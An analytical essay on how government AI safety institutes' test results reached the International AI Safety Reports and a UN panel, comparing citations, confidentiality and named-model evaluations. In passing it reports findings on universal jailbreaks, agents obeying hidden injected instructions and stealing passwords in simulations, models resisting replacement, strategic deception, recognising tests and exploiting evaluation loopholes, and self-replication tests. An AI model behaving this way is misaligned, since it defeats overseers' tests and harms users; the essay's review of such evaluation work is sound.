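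This doesn't make the sentence wrong. It summarizes a section that draws on dozens of sources. The International AI Safety Report also adds the qualification that real attempts to develop such weapons still required substantial extra resources and expertise, which no test score could show. That qualification is probably more useful to a minister than Purple's chemistry scores.

Later in the same paragraph, the International AI Safety Report describes new experiments in which an AI system "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet" at planning the production of biological weapons. It says "one AI company" responded by raising its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from low to medium. The report doesn't name the company, but the description fits OpenAI, which made that change when it released a preview of o1 in September 2024. If the company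 is OpenAI, the most alarming biological finding in the summary probably came from a developer's test of its own model, though a reader could easily take it for independent or government work.

Citing the joint Claude report would have preserved more information, even in an equally short sentence. That report names the model, gives its release date, and describes separately what the US and UK teams did. The May results, which the Safety Report cites instead, identify five models only by colour.

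Nobody outside OpenAI and the institutes can establish how the tested version of o1 differed from the released one unless one of them discloses it. The International AI Safety Report could not have resolved this uncertainty, but it could have kept the words "a version of", as a careful summary should.

### The interim report of May 2024

Seventy-five experts produced the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in about six months. UK AISI announced it shortly before the Seoul summit, in the same progress report as its own first set of results, so almost no published government test results were available for the interim edition to cite.

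The report's writers had close contact with people in the government AI safety institutes. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave comments, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed as a senior adviser before he joined US AISI.

In the interim report, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks "could emerge", and that researchers disagreed about how likely this was. In the January 2025 report, they wrote that evidence of such risks was "gradually emerging" and pointed to new models' performance in tests of scientific reasoning and programming. The conclusion had become firmer in eight months, but the institutes' published results can explain little of the change, because most of the new evidence came from the companies and from academics.

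### What the authors said about missing information

The International AI Safety Report acknowledged that its writers had limited information. It listed how policymakers could best get access to safety-relevant information about general-purpose AI among the questions on which progress would help. It also described an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for proof may be unprepared.

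The International AI Safety Report gave two examples of missing information, with different causes. One was training data. The report noted that, for commercial and legal reasons, companies had become less willing to disclose this data while the law on collecting it was uncertain, and that this made it harder for outsiders to do safety research. A change in the law or clearer court rulings might help.

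The other cause was government secrecy. The International AI Safety Report said that a full assessment of biological and chemical risk was difficult because much of the relevant research was classified. More openness from developers would not have solved this problem. Some of the governments that had asked for the report were presumably withholding part of the evidence from its authors.

Unpublished institute tests added to the gap, whether or not they were classified. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* later acknowledged that the institute had until then "primarily shared" its results within government and with AI companies. The British government therefore probably had test results relevant to the International AI Safety Report's conclusions that its authors could not cite.

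## During 2025: new ways for test results to become public

By the end of 2024, the UK and US institutes had published test results for only two models by name. Many more results became public in 2025, mostly in ways that did not require a developer to agree to a government report on its newest model. The institutes pooled their results, studied models already on sale, tested Chinese models that anyone can download, and left it to developers to describe the most sensitive tests.

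### Pooled results without model names

UK AISI released the year's broadest publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems and covers hacking, chemistry and biology, models' ability to work alone, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. For most tests, the institute gave each model every task ten times and averaged the success rates. Many of the charts show the best score any model had reached by a given date.

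UK AISI did not name the models or companies in its results, saying that it wanted to show general trends rather than compare developers. The institute had tested some models before release or with different safeguards from the public version, and a chart without names can also include those tests without disclosing which company supplied each model.

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by 2025 they completed 50% on average. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete a task that normally requires ten years of experience. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, the success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. On simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%, though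 the later steps remained difficult.

Some of the biology figures are easy to misread. UK AISI reports that models beat experts by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions. That is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the best model must have scored about 61%. UK AISI also found that non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. The institute doesn't say there which model people used, how many took part or how often each group succeeded, so a reader can't turn the ratio into a practical estimate of risk.

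The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, meaning a method that gets past safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. An expert needed ten minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. A government choosing between suppliers would want to know which systems these were.

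The claim about hacking tasks is a reasonable example of how much an outsider can check. UK AISI estimated that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. It measured length by how long a human expert would need, based on experts' estimates. The text also gives two task lengths, less than ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025.

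Those two figures are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. If models went from nine minutes to 60 in about 30 months, the length doubled every 11 months, but if they started at one minute, it doubled every five. A reader could estimate more values from the chart and fit a new line, and could probably guess some of the models from their release dates. But the reader would still be relying on the institute's scores, because neither the tasks nor the list of models is public. UK AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is consistent with an upper bound of eight, but nobody outside the institute could have derived it from the December figures.

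The institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months, using scores from METR and from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. Outsiders can check this trend more thoroughly than any other in the document, because anyone can go back to the two organisations' named results. It is also the trend that depends least on government testing.

### A staff paper with the models named

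The part of the Trends Report on political persuasion draws on a scientific paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which measured how far 19 language models could shift people's opinions. Five of the ten authors worked at UK AISI and the others at universities. The team released a preprint in July and published the paper in *Science* in December.

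The researchers recruited UK adults through an online survey platform, with 76,977 participants across three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference between the groups' final opinions on a 100-point scale.

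The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The two versions are probably about the same size, so the gain seems to have come from the later stages of training. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. They also tested a small open model that can run on a laptop, using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to about nine, level with the older GPT-4o.

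Giving a model personal details about the user added less than one point. Telling it to present many facts worked better than any other tactic, including storytelling and moral appeals, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may be a side effect, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

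Confidentiality did little to limit this study. The models were free to download or already available to customers, and the researchers trained their GPT-4o selector through OpenAI's ordinary commercial service. They registered their plans in advance and published their code. Another team could repeat most of the work, but couldn't do the same for any trend based on UK AISI's private tasks.

Readers can also check the institute's summary against the paper, and two statements in the Trends Report don't hold up well. UK AISI wrote that persuasiveness rises with model size for both the open models and companies' own models. But Hackenburg and colleagues found a reliable rise only among models they had given identical final training. For the companies' models, they estimated a rise of 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, with an uncertainty range of -1.2 to 1.9, so there may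 be no rise. The institute also wrote that greater size reduces accuracy, although its own chart shows the larger open models making more accurate claims.

In this chart, the Trends Report calls three of the models A, B and C. The paper has the same chart with names, and comparing the two captions shows that Model B is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The names were already public, so the institute probably left them out for consistency with the rest of the report.

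The main drawbacks of a paper like this for a scientific reader are delay and limited coverage. The team finished its experiments in May 2025, and newer models were on sale by the time *Science* published the results. The participants were also paid, and the team doubts that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political arguments with a chatbot. Most importantly, researchers can study persuasion openly, whereas a paper on whether an unreleased model helps people make a pathogen would face nearly all the barriers that this one avoided.

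### Chinese models that anyone can download

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters. It can run the model on its own computers and publish whatever it finds. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published its evaluation on 30 September 2025.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 sets of tests, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies. On software and hacking, the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap was wider on security. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely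 as those built on US models to obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working on, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

CAISI had political reasons to publish. President Trump had directed it, in his AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's announcement opened with Commerce Secretary Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but this did not test for political bias in general. MeriTalk noted that the American models in the comparison did not include xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language.

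The framing doesn't make the scores wrong, and the security gaps are too large to dismiss as spin. But they may partly come from comparing a bare model with a finished product. A company that sells access to a closed model can add filters around it, while an institute that downloads an open model gets the model without them. If CAISI tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their developers' services, such filters may explain some of the gap between 94% and 8%. The gap would still matter to a business choosing a model, but less to a scientist comparing how two companies train theirs.

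CAISI found that a US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the US model as GPT-5 mini. MeriTalk misreported this as DeepSeek costing 35% more, when the correct figure is about 54% more. Readers could catch the error because the original result was public.

In December CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These are some of its results, as percentages of tasks solved:

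| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

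CAISI described Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Readers can check that description against the published scores. Kimi gained nearly 14 points on one hacking test and nothing on the other. In mathematics, it narrowly beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025 but trailed it by more than seven points on OTIS-AIME 2025. Readers can't check the wording of the Trends Report in this way for an individual model.

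Readers can't fully check results from private tests. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% and DeepSeek 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software tasks. On PortBench, a set that CAISI had built and kept private, they scored 78% and 44%. DeepSeek may have seen some of the public questions in training, which would make the private test the better guide, or PortBench may measure something else. The headline estimate of an eight-month lag comes from a combined measure of capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and outsiders have to take part of that estimate on trust.

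This route skews the American public record towards foreign models. Under the Action Plan, as CAISI describes it, the center is to assess both American and foreign systems but specifically to publish evaluations of the Chinese ones. American models appear in these documents for comparison, in versions already available to customers. CAISI has completed dozens of other evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but the public knows little about them. The route continued in July 2026, when CAISI assessed a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, using both its own tests and the developer's reported scores.

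The tilt towards open models partly results from the tilt towards China, whose leading developers often publish their weights. This tilt towards open models could mislead a reviewer who counts published weaknesses. DeepSeek's long list of known problems shows that its models have serious flaws, but an American model with a shorter list may have had its worst results withheld. UK AISI corrects some of this in 2026 by publishing results for named American models, but those are mostly about hacking.

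### What developers put in their system cards

Tests of the newest closed models mostly reached the public through the companies. A system card has advantages over the other routes because it usually comes out with the model, names the model, and contains only what the developer has agreed to disclose. But the developer decides how much space to give a government test, and often how to describe it.

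Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, includes UK AISI's findings on whether the model acted to preserve itself in simulated tasks, for example by resisting replacement. An early version of the model did this 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. UK AISI designed and checked the automated judge that classified the behaviour, but its tests built on a tool Anthropic shared and a scenario from Anthropic's earlier research.

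The institute probably wrote this passage itself, since it has the British spellings "behaviours", "scepticism" and "rigour", while Anthropic's own text has "behavior". The passage also includes the institute's warning that its numbers show differences between models, not how often the behaviour would occur in normal use. Including an evaluator's own words is good practice because it makes it harder for a company to soften a result by rephrasing it.

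Even so, the ratios leave out the underlying rates, which are needed to interpret them. A 1.9 times reduction could be a fall from 80% to 42%, which would be alarming, or from 0.8% to 0.42%, which might be trivial. Apollo Research, which tested an early version of the model for the same card, gave percentages. It found strategic deception in 0% of cases, against up to 12% for the comparison models, and added that the model often recognised that it was being tested, which may have lowered the rate. UK AISI could have given its percentages with the same warning it gave for the ratios.

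OpenAI seems to give the institute less room. Its 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has a section on UK AISI's tests of the model's cyber safeguards, but the contents list shows four other headings on the same page, so the section can fill only part of a page. That leaves little room for the number of attempts, the methods used and the failures. The institute's public results on GPT-5.5 don't supply these details, because they cover the model's hacking ability rather than how well its safeguards prevent misuse.

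OpenAI's other account of government testing, a company post from September 2025, covers ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes UK AISI's attempts since May to get around the safeguards against biological misuse, which are part of ongoing work not tied to one launch. OpenAI's own policies define "misuse" here, so the company set the standard as well as the wording. OpenAI also reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attack that combined them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

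This account is useful and more specific than most. It also describes the kind of failure a company can disclose most comfortably, because it was fixed quickly. Readers can't tell whether the institutes found other problems that took months to fix or that OpenAI decided to accept. When US AISI and UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they published their own technical report, so readers did not have to depend on what the company chose to disclose. The developers' accounts of the tests described here were a step back from that independent reporting.

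### Joint exercises by the institutes' network

The international network also published results, from tests that several governments ran on the same models. Its first exercise, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In 2025 members tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. They then tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The reports on these exercises are more about how to run the tests than about what the models could do.

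Confidentiality probably explains part of this choice. A joint test of an unreleased model would require the developer to trust every participating government, and a joint test on biological weapons would require sharing hazardous questions with all of them. Each extra participant makes a leak more likely. Using open models and public test questions avoids both problems.

There were also good scientific reasons. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model because they give it different tools or amounts of time, or mark its answers differently. Until they know how much these choices affect scores, they can't tell whether a difference is meaningful. The smaller institutes also have language skills that those in London and Washington lack. Staff in Nairobi or Singapore can notice when a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili or Malay, or when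 an automated judge misunderstands the reply.

These exercises offer little recent evidence on dangerous capabilities, but they help reviewers interpret results from elsewhere. If one model's score changes a great deal with the language or the marking method, a small difference between two models in a system card may mean very little.

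## February 2026: government test results in the second International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, came out on 3 February 2026, after a year in which the institutes had published much more than before. It concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable models and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. This brought the report closer to the institutes' own work, because the emerging risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, all of which the institutes test for.

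The new edition still uses very few government test results. In its capabilities chapter and misuse sections, the only official UK AISI test results are those the first edition cited, from tests of five unnamed models in April 2024. Institute staff contributed more through research papers and guides to testing. The most prominent statement about biological weapons rests largely on developers' conclusions from tests of their own models.

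### The Key Updates of autumn 2025

The first edition covered research only up to early December 2024, so its newest evidence was 14 months old when the second edition appeared. Bengio's team tried to shorten this gap with two Key Updates, shorter reports on the most important developments between editions. In the foreword to the first Key Update (*International AI Safety Report 2025*), Bengio (2025) wrote that AI can change significantly within months and sometimes weeks.

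The two Key Updates together covered most of what the institutes test. The first, published in October, covered advances in model capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cyber security and human oversight. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The updates can bring published test results to governments faster. For example, CAISI released its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September, and a Key Update could have passed on its findings about weak safeguards within weeks. But the updates don't help with confidential results. Like the full reports, the second update describes itself as "a synthesis of the existing research" in its disclaimer, so an institute still has to publish a result before the writers can use it.

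### The same count, a year later

The 2025 and 2026 reports both number their references in order of first citation. The 2026 report has more than 1,450 references, and the first 725 run from the opening chapter to the early part of the section on loss of control. The 595 references in the 2025 count end at almost the same point, so the two sets cover similar subjects. Both sets leave out references first cited in the later chapters on risk management, which contain the main discussion of safeguards.

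The table counts each reference once, by publisher and title. As before, it counts only the company and independent documents that are easiest to identify.

| Kind of evidence | 2025 report (first 595 references) | 2026 report (first 725 references) |
|---|---|---|
| Government test of a named model | 0 | 0, plus 1 borderline case (NIST's post on hijacked AI agents) |
| Government results without model names | 1 (UK AISI's May 2024 results) | 1 (the same results) |
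| Research and guidance by institute staff | 1 (UK AISI's approach to evaluations) | 5 UK AISI publications and at least 1 scientific paper |
| Developer's document that mentions a government test | At least 1 | At least 2 (the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o1) |
| Developer's own tests | 8 other system cards or model cards, plus many papers | 10 other system cards or model cards, plus many papers |
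| Tests by academics or independent evaluators | 4 works from METR and its predecessor, plus many academic papers | 8 works from METR, plus many academic papers |

The borderline case is a January 2025 NIST technical post on attacks that hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material the agent works on. The post is mainly about how to improve tests for this weakness, so it belongs with the papers on method as much as with the results.

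The number of documents from the institutes and NIST rose from two to at least eight. Most of the increase is in the third row, where UK AISI's publications include a protocol for drawing out a model's full ability, a toolkit for running agents safely during tests, and a study of the limitations of current systems. These help readers understand how to test a model, but a minister would learn little from them about what a particular model can do.

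The study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, half of whose authors worked at UK AISI, is the only cited scientific paper that certainly has institute staff among its authors. Three more papers seem to, though the reference list gives no affiliations. One is about removing dangerous material from training data, another is about attackers who corrupt that data, and the third presents RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself to other computers. Even with these three, the institutes account for about 1.5% of the 725 references.

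Company sources grew slightly as a share of references, from about a fifth in the first edition to a little under a quarter in the second. More than 160 of the second edition's 725 references have the asterisk that marks company sources.

The institute research cited in the report often had a co-author who also worked on the report. Helen Margetts, who co-wrote the persuasion study, was a senior adviser, and her co-authors Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt were informal reviewers. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper on removing dangerous training data, and Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the paper on corrupting training data, both belonged to the writing group. These people are prominent in their fields, and nothing suggests that they pushed their own work. But experts tend to cite research they already know, which puts an official report with no academic author at a disadvantage.

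### What the institute sources support

Reference numbers show only where the report first cites a source, so the account below doesn't cover later citations of the same document.

**Cyberattacks.** The second report cites UK AISI's May 2024 results near the end of its section on cyberattacks (reference 517). The same section of the first edition did not cite them, so this was a second use of the results. By then they were more than 18 months old, and models had become much better at hacking.

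The writers probably knew that the old scores were out of date. The references on either side concern test questions that leak into training data, a university-style benchmark of OpenAI's o1, UK AISI's protocol for drawing out a model's abilities, and METR's evaluation of DeepSeek-V3. The passage therefore seems to be about how well anyone can measure hacking ability, and it may cite the May 2024 results only as an example of such a test.

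The section's main claims rest on other evidence. Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. The reference list suggests that this was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If so, the most striking number on hacking came from a government contest for systems built to defend software, not from an institute's test of a frontier model. As evidence that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI, they cite security analyses by AI companies, which can see how customers use their models.

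**Biological and chemical weapons.** The biology section adds no tests by government institutes to the list, but it adds eight safety documents from developers: four from OpenAI, two from Google and two from Anthropic. These include system cards, risk management policies, and explanations of why a company had strengthened its safeguards.

These documents appear to support one of the report's most important findings, that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out in pre-deployment tests that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The executive summary doesn't name the companies, but the most likely sources are Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, OpenAI's post on preparing for future abilities in biology, and Anthropic's account of activating its stricter protections.

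A company that can't rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists, and it may add safeguards as a precaution when its tests are inconclusive. The company also chooses the threshold, designs or commissions the tests, and decides what counts as ruling out a danger. But extra safeguards cost money and can annoy customers, so a company has little reason to invent the problem. The decisions to add safeguards are good evidence that the developers took the risk seriously, but weaker evidence of how much help a novice would get.

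Independent researchers supply some of what is missing. The section cites a virology test built by outside specialists, a study by the research organisation RAND in which teams planned biological attacks with and without a language model, and a proposed standard for how developers should report their chemical and biological tests. A government study of how much a frontier model helps non-experts would have been even more useful. UK AISI published one such result in its Trends Report, but only in December.

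**Loss of control.** RepliBench is reference 723, cited among papers on whether models can deceive people, work around human oversight or recognise that someone is testing them. The papers around it come from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and academics. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working alone. RepliBench bears directly on that conclusion because it tests whether a model can copy itself. If institute staff wrote the paper, as seems likely, it is the closest this part of the report comes to a government test of a dangerous ability.

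The Safety Report used the RepliBench paper, which dates from April 2025 and was available to the writers for most of the year. The institute's own Trends Report had newer figures on self-copying, but they came too late to be included.

**Safeguards.** The report cites some of the institutes' work on safeguards before its main discussion of the subject. It first cites the paper on removing dangerous training data in its explanation of how developers build models, and UK AISI's advice on managing open-weight models in the section on cyberattacks. It cites NIST's post on hijacked agents in the section on reliability.

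The executive summary states that attackers now find it harder to get harmful answers, although rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps can still work. This agrees with UK AISI's findings in the Trends Report. As in the first edition, the summary has no reference numbers, so readers can't trace the statement to a particular test.

Institute staff made their clearest contribution on persuasion, which falls outside these four areas. The report cites the July 2025 preprint of the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The final version in *Science* would have come too late to cite.

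### Missing results, late and early

The second *International AI Safety Report* draws on work "published before December 2025". The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the most comprehensive public account of government testing, missed this cut-off because UK AISI released it that December. It is not among the safety report's 725 references, so the sections on capabilities, cyberattacks, biology and reliability do not cite it.

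The writers made some exceptions to the cut-off. The list includes a DeepSeek technical report dated December 2025, which they used as an example of a language model. It also includes a 2026 paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on how AI might develop by 2030. The OECD had developed those scenarios with the report's team, so the writers must have had its results before the paper came out. In principle, UK AISI could have shared a draft of the Trends Report in the same way, but either it did not or the writers kept to their cut-off.

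Lateness can't explain the other gaps. Among the 725 references there is no sign of three named-model evaluations that were public well before December 2025:

- the joint UK and US report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from November 2024
- the joint report on OpenAI's o1, from December 2024
- CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models, from September 2025

The oddest omission is the governments' report on o1, which came out too late for the first edition but could have been cited in the second. The 2026 report cites OpenAI's own system card for o1, which mentions the government tests but leaves out their results, and an academic paper on o1's hacking ability. A reader who follows these references won't find the governments' account of the model.

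The writers may have left these results out because they considered the models obsolete. That would make sense for a synthesis of current evidence, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than a year old by then. But the report cites older results from May 2024, and the DeepSeek evaluation was only two months old at the cut-off. The writers may also have been wary of the political framing of CAISI's document, though they could have cited its scores and ignored the rest. They did cite METR's evaluation of an earlier DeepSeek model.

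The form of these documents probably matters too. Unlike a research paper, a test report on one model has no journal, often no named scientific authors, and no general thesis that fits neatly into a literature survey. This would explain why the staff papers did better than the official evaluations, and it suggests that publishing a result is not enough to get it into an assessment.

### Could the writers see confidential results?

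UK AISI, which holds many of the unpublished results, supplied nine of the 14 people named in the report's secretariat, and Bengio's institute, Mila, supplied the other five. The UK government commissioned the report and owns the copyright, and the secretariat's email address belongs to a UK government department. An outsider could reasonably suspect that the writers knew of results they did not cite.

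For a confidential result to have shaped the text through the secretariat, five things would have to be true:

1. UK AISI held relevant results that it had not published.
2. People from UK AISI worked on the report.
3. Those people could see the unpublished results.
4. They told the writers about them.
5. The writers let the information affect what they wrote.

The first two are documented. UK AISI has acknowledged that before the Trends Report it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and its staff are on the contributor list.

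The third is doubtful, because only people on a named list may see material from a pre-deployment test, and someone who organises reviews and meetings for an international report would have no obvious reason to be on that list. The press release from Bengio's office, distributed by PR Newswire, describes the secretariat's role as "operational support", which fits this reading. One of the nine could still have also worked on testing, or heard about a result from a colleague.

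There is no public evidence for the fourth. Telling the writers about a company's unreleased model would probably break the institute's access terms, and the institute could lose its next test if the information leaked. The absence of the Trends Report from the Safety Report also counts against a close channel. If the institute shared information freely with the writers, findings from its own flagship publication would be among the first things to expect in the Safety Report, especially since the institute was about to publish them anyway.

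The fifth conflicts with the report's rules. Bengio and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis of existing research, limit it to published evidence, and support their statements with numbered references that anyone can look up. They could not openly base a claim on a confidential result because they would have no reference to cite.

These rules determine what the writers could cite, but unpublished test results could still influence what they wrote. Suppose a reviewer knows from an unpublished test that a new model is much better at hacking than any public result suggests. The reviewer could advise the writers to soften a reassuring sentence without explaining why, and the writers could agree because the public evidence was thin. The reviewer would not have disclosed the result, and the reference list would not show its influence.

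The people best placed to do this may have worked outside UK AISI. Drafts went to 18 companies and industry groups, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These developers know the results of their own unpublished tests and have often seen what the institutes found. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers before release, had a staff member in the writing group. No member of the writing team gave a government testing institute as their affiliation. The report also lists about 70 informal reviewers without their affiliations, so outsiders can't easily tell how many had access to government results.

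Company reviewers have their own interests. They might point out a factual mistake or argue that a worrying result no longer applies to a newer model that only they have tested. In the second case, the writers have to judge a claim they can't check. Reviewers have no veto under the report's procedure, since the writers consider feedback and include it "where appropriate".

Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". This means that neither the UK government nor a company could dictate the text, but it did not guarantee the writers access to everything the government knew.

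The public record makes it very unlikely that any claim in the report depends on a confidential government result. It is less certain that no such result influenced the wording, but the executive summary can be explained without one. Its main findings on hacking, biological weapons and AI systems working alone all have plausible public sources. A hidden influence would be easier to suspect if the conclusions went further than those sources.

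### The missing American nominee

The January 2025 report had an official from the US Commerce Department on its advisory panel, but a year later the US had no one on the panel. The abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) says that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated panel members. The complete list in the full report includes China but not the US.

The list gives no reason for the absence, which does not prove that Washington rejected the findings. The Trump administration might have declined an invitation, objected to the report or not put anyone forward. The change does fit the administration's wider move away from the language of AI safety, since the US center had dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025.

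Nominating someone to the panel would not have meant endorsing the report either, since the panel gives only technical feedback. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported the work. Americans were also well represented in other roles. Writers came from Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, and several of the biggest American developers reviewed drafts.

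Without an official US nominee, the writers lacked a contact who knew what the US center had done. A nominee could have drawn their attention to the DeepSeek evaluation or asked the center whether it could release anything else. This might not have changed much, because the Commerce Department had a seat in 2025 and the first edition still left out the joint report on Claude. But the US tests more American models before release than it publishes results for, so a well-informed contact from the US would have been more valuable than one from any other country.

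### What the report tells governments about missing evidence

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They write that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that fast development can pressure companies to favour speed over managing risk. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world.

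Tests can overstate a model's ability, because a model may do well on exam-style questions and then fail at a messy real task. They can also miss dangers. The second International AI Safety Report says it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could reach the public with dangerous abilities that no one has found.

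This warning applies to government tests as much as to developers' tests. A model that UK AISI tests with its safeguards off can still recognise an artificial task. Secret results may be less reliable than published ones, because outside scientists have had no chance to find faults in the method.

The report's account of what is missing has changed since the first edition. In January 2025 the writers said that classified research made it hard to assess biological and chemical risks fully. In 2026 the executive summary says that it is still difficult to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, hold back people who want these weapons. It mentions developers' reasons for secrecy but not those of governments. The conclusion lists four recurring gaps:

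- how models acquire new abilities and why they behave as they do
- how well test scores predict real-world effects
- how common and severe the harms from AI are
- whether today's safeguards will work on more capable models

The list omits results that governments hold but have not published, although these bear on at least the second and fourth items. UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems by then and had repeatedly attacked the safeguards of several. A government reading the report could easily conclude that nobody had the evidence, when in some cases another government had it but hadn't released it.

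The omission is understandable. Writers who haven't seen a result can't describe what it would add, and they may not know it exists. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so it was unlikely to recommend that its sponsor publish more. But it could have stated as a fact that governments hold relevant unpublished test results, and UK AISI's own statements would have supported this.

The chapter on resilience, which covers how societies can prepare for harm from AI, comes closest to suggesting a remedy. Bengio and colleagues write that legal and practical ways to share data across borders among developers, operators of critical infrastructure and public authorities could help build better evidence. They also note that methods for measuring AI's abilities and risks are still at an early stage. The chapter mentions UK AISI as a funder that gives grants of up to £200,000 each to projects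 that protect society from AI-related harm.

Sharing more data would fill some of the gaps but would not fix a poor test. If a model recognised an institute's test and behaved unusually well, releasing its score more widely would mislead more people. To judge a result, reviewers would also need the institute to report how often the model seemed to recognise the test, how many attempts it had and which safeguards were on.

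## 2025 to July 2026: the UN panel's powers and the evidence in its first report

The UN panel released its first report almost five months after the second International AI Safety Report, so it could use results published too late for the earlier report. The most important were in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, public since December 2025. None of the 386 entries in the panel's reference list is an official publication by a government testing institute. The panel had no confidential results to work with because of the resolution that created it, but the resolution does not explain why the panel left out the institutes' official publications.

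### The panel's task and its members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) asks the panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel presents one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. In the UN News article *Putting humans at the centre*, Lennon and Mohamed (2026) add that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

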